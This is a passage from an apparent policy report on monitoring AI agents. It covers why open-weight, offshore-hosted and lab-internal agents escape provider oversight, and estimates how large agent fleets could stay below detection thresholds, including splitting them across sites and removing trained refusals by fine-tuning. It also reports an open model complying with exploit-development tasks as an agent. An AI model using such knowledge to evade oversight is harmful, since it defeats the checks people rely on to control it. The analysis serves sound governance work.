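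To measure the burden, a regulator would need data on refusals, successful appeals and compliance costs, broken down by company size, country and type of work. If providers refused many security researchers, and most of those refused then won their appeals, that would be a clear sign of de-risking. A government could also start the checks at a few providers and compare their customers with those of similar providers that hadn't started them.

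A count of refusals would still exclude people who saw the identity requirement and never applied. A provider could estimate their number by counting the people who reach the page that asks for a document and stop there.

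## Agents that run outside the view of clouds and providers

Someone deterred by a provider's identity check can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. No provider then receives the agent's requests, so outsiders have no server records or account to examine. Oversight has similar gaps when an agent runs on a cloud in a country that doesn't require these checks, or inside the laboratory that developed its model.

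### What a download removes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access to the model. A developer who publishes the weights gives up that control permanently, because anyone can copy the files and pass them on.

| Lever | Effect on an agent that runs on owned hardware |
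|---|---|
| Request logs and usage reports | None: no request reaches a provider |
| Customer checks by clouds and model providers | None: there is no account to open |
| Suspending a user, updating safeguards, withdrawing the model | None: the user already has a copy |
| Refusals trained into the model | Weak: further training can remove them |
| Chip telemetry | Works only if the owner can't forge the readings |
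| Tracking of chip sales | Can work for data-centre chips, much less for gaming cards |
| Checks by banks, email hosts and other outside companies | Unchanged |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, would refuse to help with hacking. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when working as an agent on ten exploit-development tasks. CAISI had downloaded the weights and run the model on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai would have had no log of the tests.

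The last row of the table matters for the shop agent, which still needs a bank account and suppliers wherever its model runs. *Beyond Training* similarly distinguishes controls inside a model, which fine-tuning can remove, from controls on outside platforms, which can persist.

Downloading a model is poor evidence of bad intent, because many companies host models themselves to keep their data private. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

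### Fitting a model into memory

Whether an operator can run a model at home depends mostly on memory. The chips have to hold all the weights, including those that a given token doesn't use:

memory for the weights, in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users can round them to four bits, usually with some loss of quality. At four bits, a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 16 GB and a model with one trillion needs about 500 GB.

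Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of memory, according to a conference talk written up by AI Engineer. Epoch AI put its price at under $2,500 in August 2025. A server with eight H200 chips, with 141 GB each, has 1,128 GB.

The 32-billion-parameter model therefore fits on the gaming card with about 16 GB left for working memory, most of which goes to the values the model stores for each token of context. Suppose the model has 64 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token, at two bytes a number:

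2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 ≈ 262,000 bytes per token

The shop agent's 30,000 tokens of history would take about 7.9 GB, which would fit on one gaming card alongside the model. The 119,000 tokens that programming agents typically carry would take about 31 GB, which would not fit unless the operator also stored the values for those tokens less precisely. DeepSWE is a programming agent with 32 billion parameters, so somebody could run it on one gaming card with a shorter context.

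The trillion-parameter model would need 16 such cards for its weights alone, but it fits in the eight-chip server with 628 GB to spare. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters. At eight bits per parameter, it would take up 1,100 GB of that server and leave almost no room for context.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models that can run on a single gaming card matched the most advanced models of six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks. Ahmad Osman, who gave the talk about the RTX 5090, predicts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will fit on that card by late 2027.

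### How far behind open models are

Larger open models are closer to the frontier. From January to May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI's July estimate covers only cyber tasks, on which GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks. This is a reason not to assume that the lag is still shrinking, but it doesn't show that the lag has grown again, because the two organizations use different tests.

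The lag also depends on when it is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts each open model's lag from the date a public closed model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model, and it was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

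These figures come mostly from general benchmarks, but agents have to work through long tasks. AISI ran GLM-5.2 on the 32-step simulated attack that McFadyen and colleagues also used. On average, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

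CAISI found a larger gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on a private programming test than on a public one. On the private test, PortBench, a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the public SWE-bench Verified, they scored 75% and 81%. But Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, points out that CAISI and Epoch AI test models in simple, standardized loops rather than in the agent software that developers train their models to use. The scores may therefore understate what a skilled operator can get out of a model.

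Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on how long a task models can complete. It found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, which means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long.

Evidence on newer open models is more scattered, but it suggests that they make quite capable agents. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's models commercially successful. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, although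 one benchmark is weak evidence of whether a model can work independently for months.

An operator who hosts the best open model therefore gives up a few months of progress, and probably more on the longest tasks. That is a small loss for someone who wants to avoid a provider.

### Clouds outside the rules

An operator without hardware can rent it in a country that has no reporting rules. The cloud company there may keep detailed records, but a foreign regulator can't simply order it to hand them over.

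Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits cloud access for countries that don't join, apparently to stop them from renting chips they can't buy. A government would need a separate rule to stop its own companies from renting chips abroad, and it might have to enforce that rule through payment records or network traffic.

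The developer of a closed model decides which clouds may host its weights and could refuse clouds that don't report. An operator using one of those clouds would then need an open-weight model or one developed in the cloud's country. For most countries, the advantage of staying with regulated suppliers therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. It would be smaller in a country with its own leading developers, and would disappear if somebody stole the weights of a frontier model.

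### Agents inside a laboratory

A laboratory that runs agents on its own model is the developer, the provider and the user, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face incident. It has no customer declaration to compare with its logs, and no outside supplier checks them. Its internal agents may also be more capable than any on sale, because laboratories may reach a given score privately before they release a model, as Raschka notes.

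California has the most specific rules for this case. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from internal use. The transparency report is due only when a model is released, so the developer doesn't need one for a model it keeps inside the company.

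New York's act closely follows California's, and its disclosure statement also seems to cover purely internal use, because a large developer needs one even to operate a model. *Beyond Training* cites Pistillo's analysis that the EU's AI Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. How to apply the Act's duties to a model running inside a company has mostly not been worked out yet.

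Neither state's law requires a list of internal agents and their permissions. This gap is easier to close than the one left by open weights, because the companies are few and their data centres are known. An inspector would need access to the logs and some assurance that the logs are complete, but wouldn't have to find the agents.

### Could a government still limit large fleets?

Inference-side control seems futile against a determined operator with one agent. The operators a government most wants to find have the strongest reason to use a downloaded model, and nobody can recall the weights. Control can still work on other operators, because renting a model is easier than running a server and the best closed models are still ahead of downloadable ones. AISI also argues that this lag gives defenders time to prepare before a new capability becomes available without safeguards.

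A more hopeful view is that a large fleet of agents would be hard to hide, even if a single agent isn't, because running thousands of them takes a data centre. A government could then control how many agents run together without finding each one.

Measured numbers of agents per server are hard to find, but memory gives a rough estimate. Suppose the trillion-parameter model runs on the eight-chip server, with 628 GB free, and each agent has 100,000 tokens of context. Suppose also that the model compresses its stored values to about 70 kilobytes per token, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Each agent then needs 7 GB:

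628 / 7 ≈ 90 agents per server

The agents would run at a useful speed. Each chip reads its memory at most once to generate one token for every agent. An H200 can read its 141 GB of memory in about 0.03 seconds, so each agent could generate up to 34 tokens a second, and somewhat fewer in practice.

| Agents at once | Servers | Chips | Approximate power | What the site looks like if nobody hides it |
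|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 96 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container |
| 10,000 | 112 | 896 | 0.9 MW | A building with ordinary commercial cooling |
| 100,000 | 1,112 | 8,896 | 9 MW | Close to the size that satellites can reliably find |
| 1,000,000 | 11,112 | 88,896 | 90 MW | A large data centre, difficult to conceal |

The last two columns are based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, which put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 MW. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Electricity records don't help much to identify such a site either, because an estimated 1,325 to 30,000 data centres worldwide are at least as large.

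The hopeful view fails for thousands of agents, and this result doesn't depend much on the assumptions. If the model stored 262,000 bytes per token, as in the gaming-card example, a server would hold about 24 agents and a fleet of 10,000 would need about 3,300 chips, which is still below the size that satellites can reliably find. A server might instead support more than 90 agents if it moved their contexts to ordinary memory while they waited for tools.

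An operator could also split a larger fleet across locations because, as Ord points out, inference is much easier to spread out than training. For example, 100,000 agents could run at ten sites that each look unremarkable. With 32-billion-parameter models, 1,000 agents could run on 1,000 gaming cards in homes and offices, for less than $2.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis.

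Cost is a stronger obstacle than visibility. At $2 per chip-hour, the 10,000-agent fleet would cost about $16 million a year, which is too much for most individuals but not for a government or a medium-sized company. Ord adds that if models come to need far more inference per task, open weights become less useful, because whoever runs them must pay for that inference. Computing may also stay scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

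Tracking new chips from the factory would still work for small sites, but it would miss many chips already in use. Public data links 15.7 million of the estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for. Most of these chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, but if each had as much memory as an H200, 1% of them would be enough to run more than 100,000 agents.
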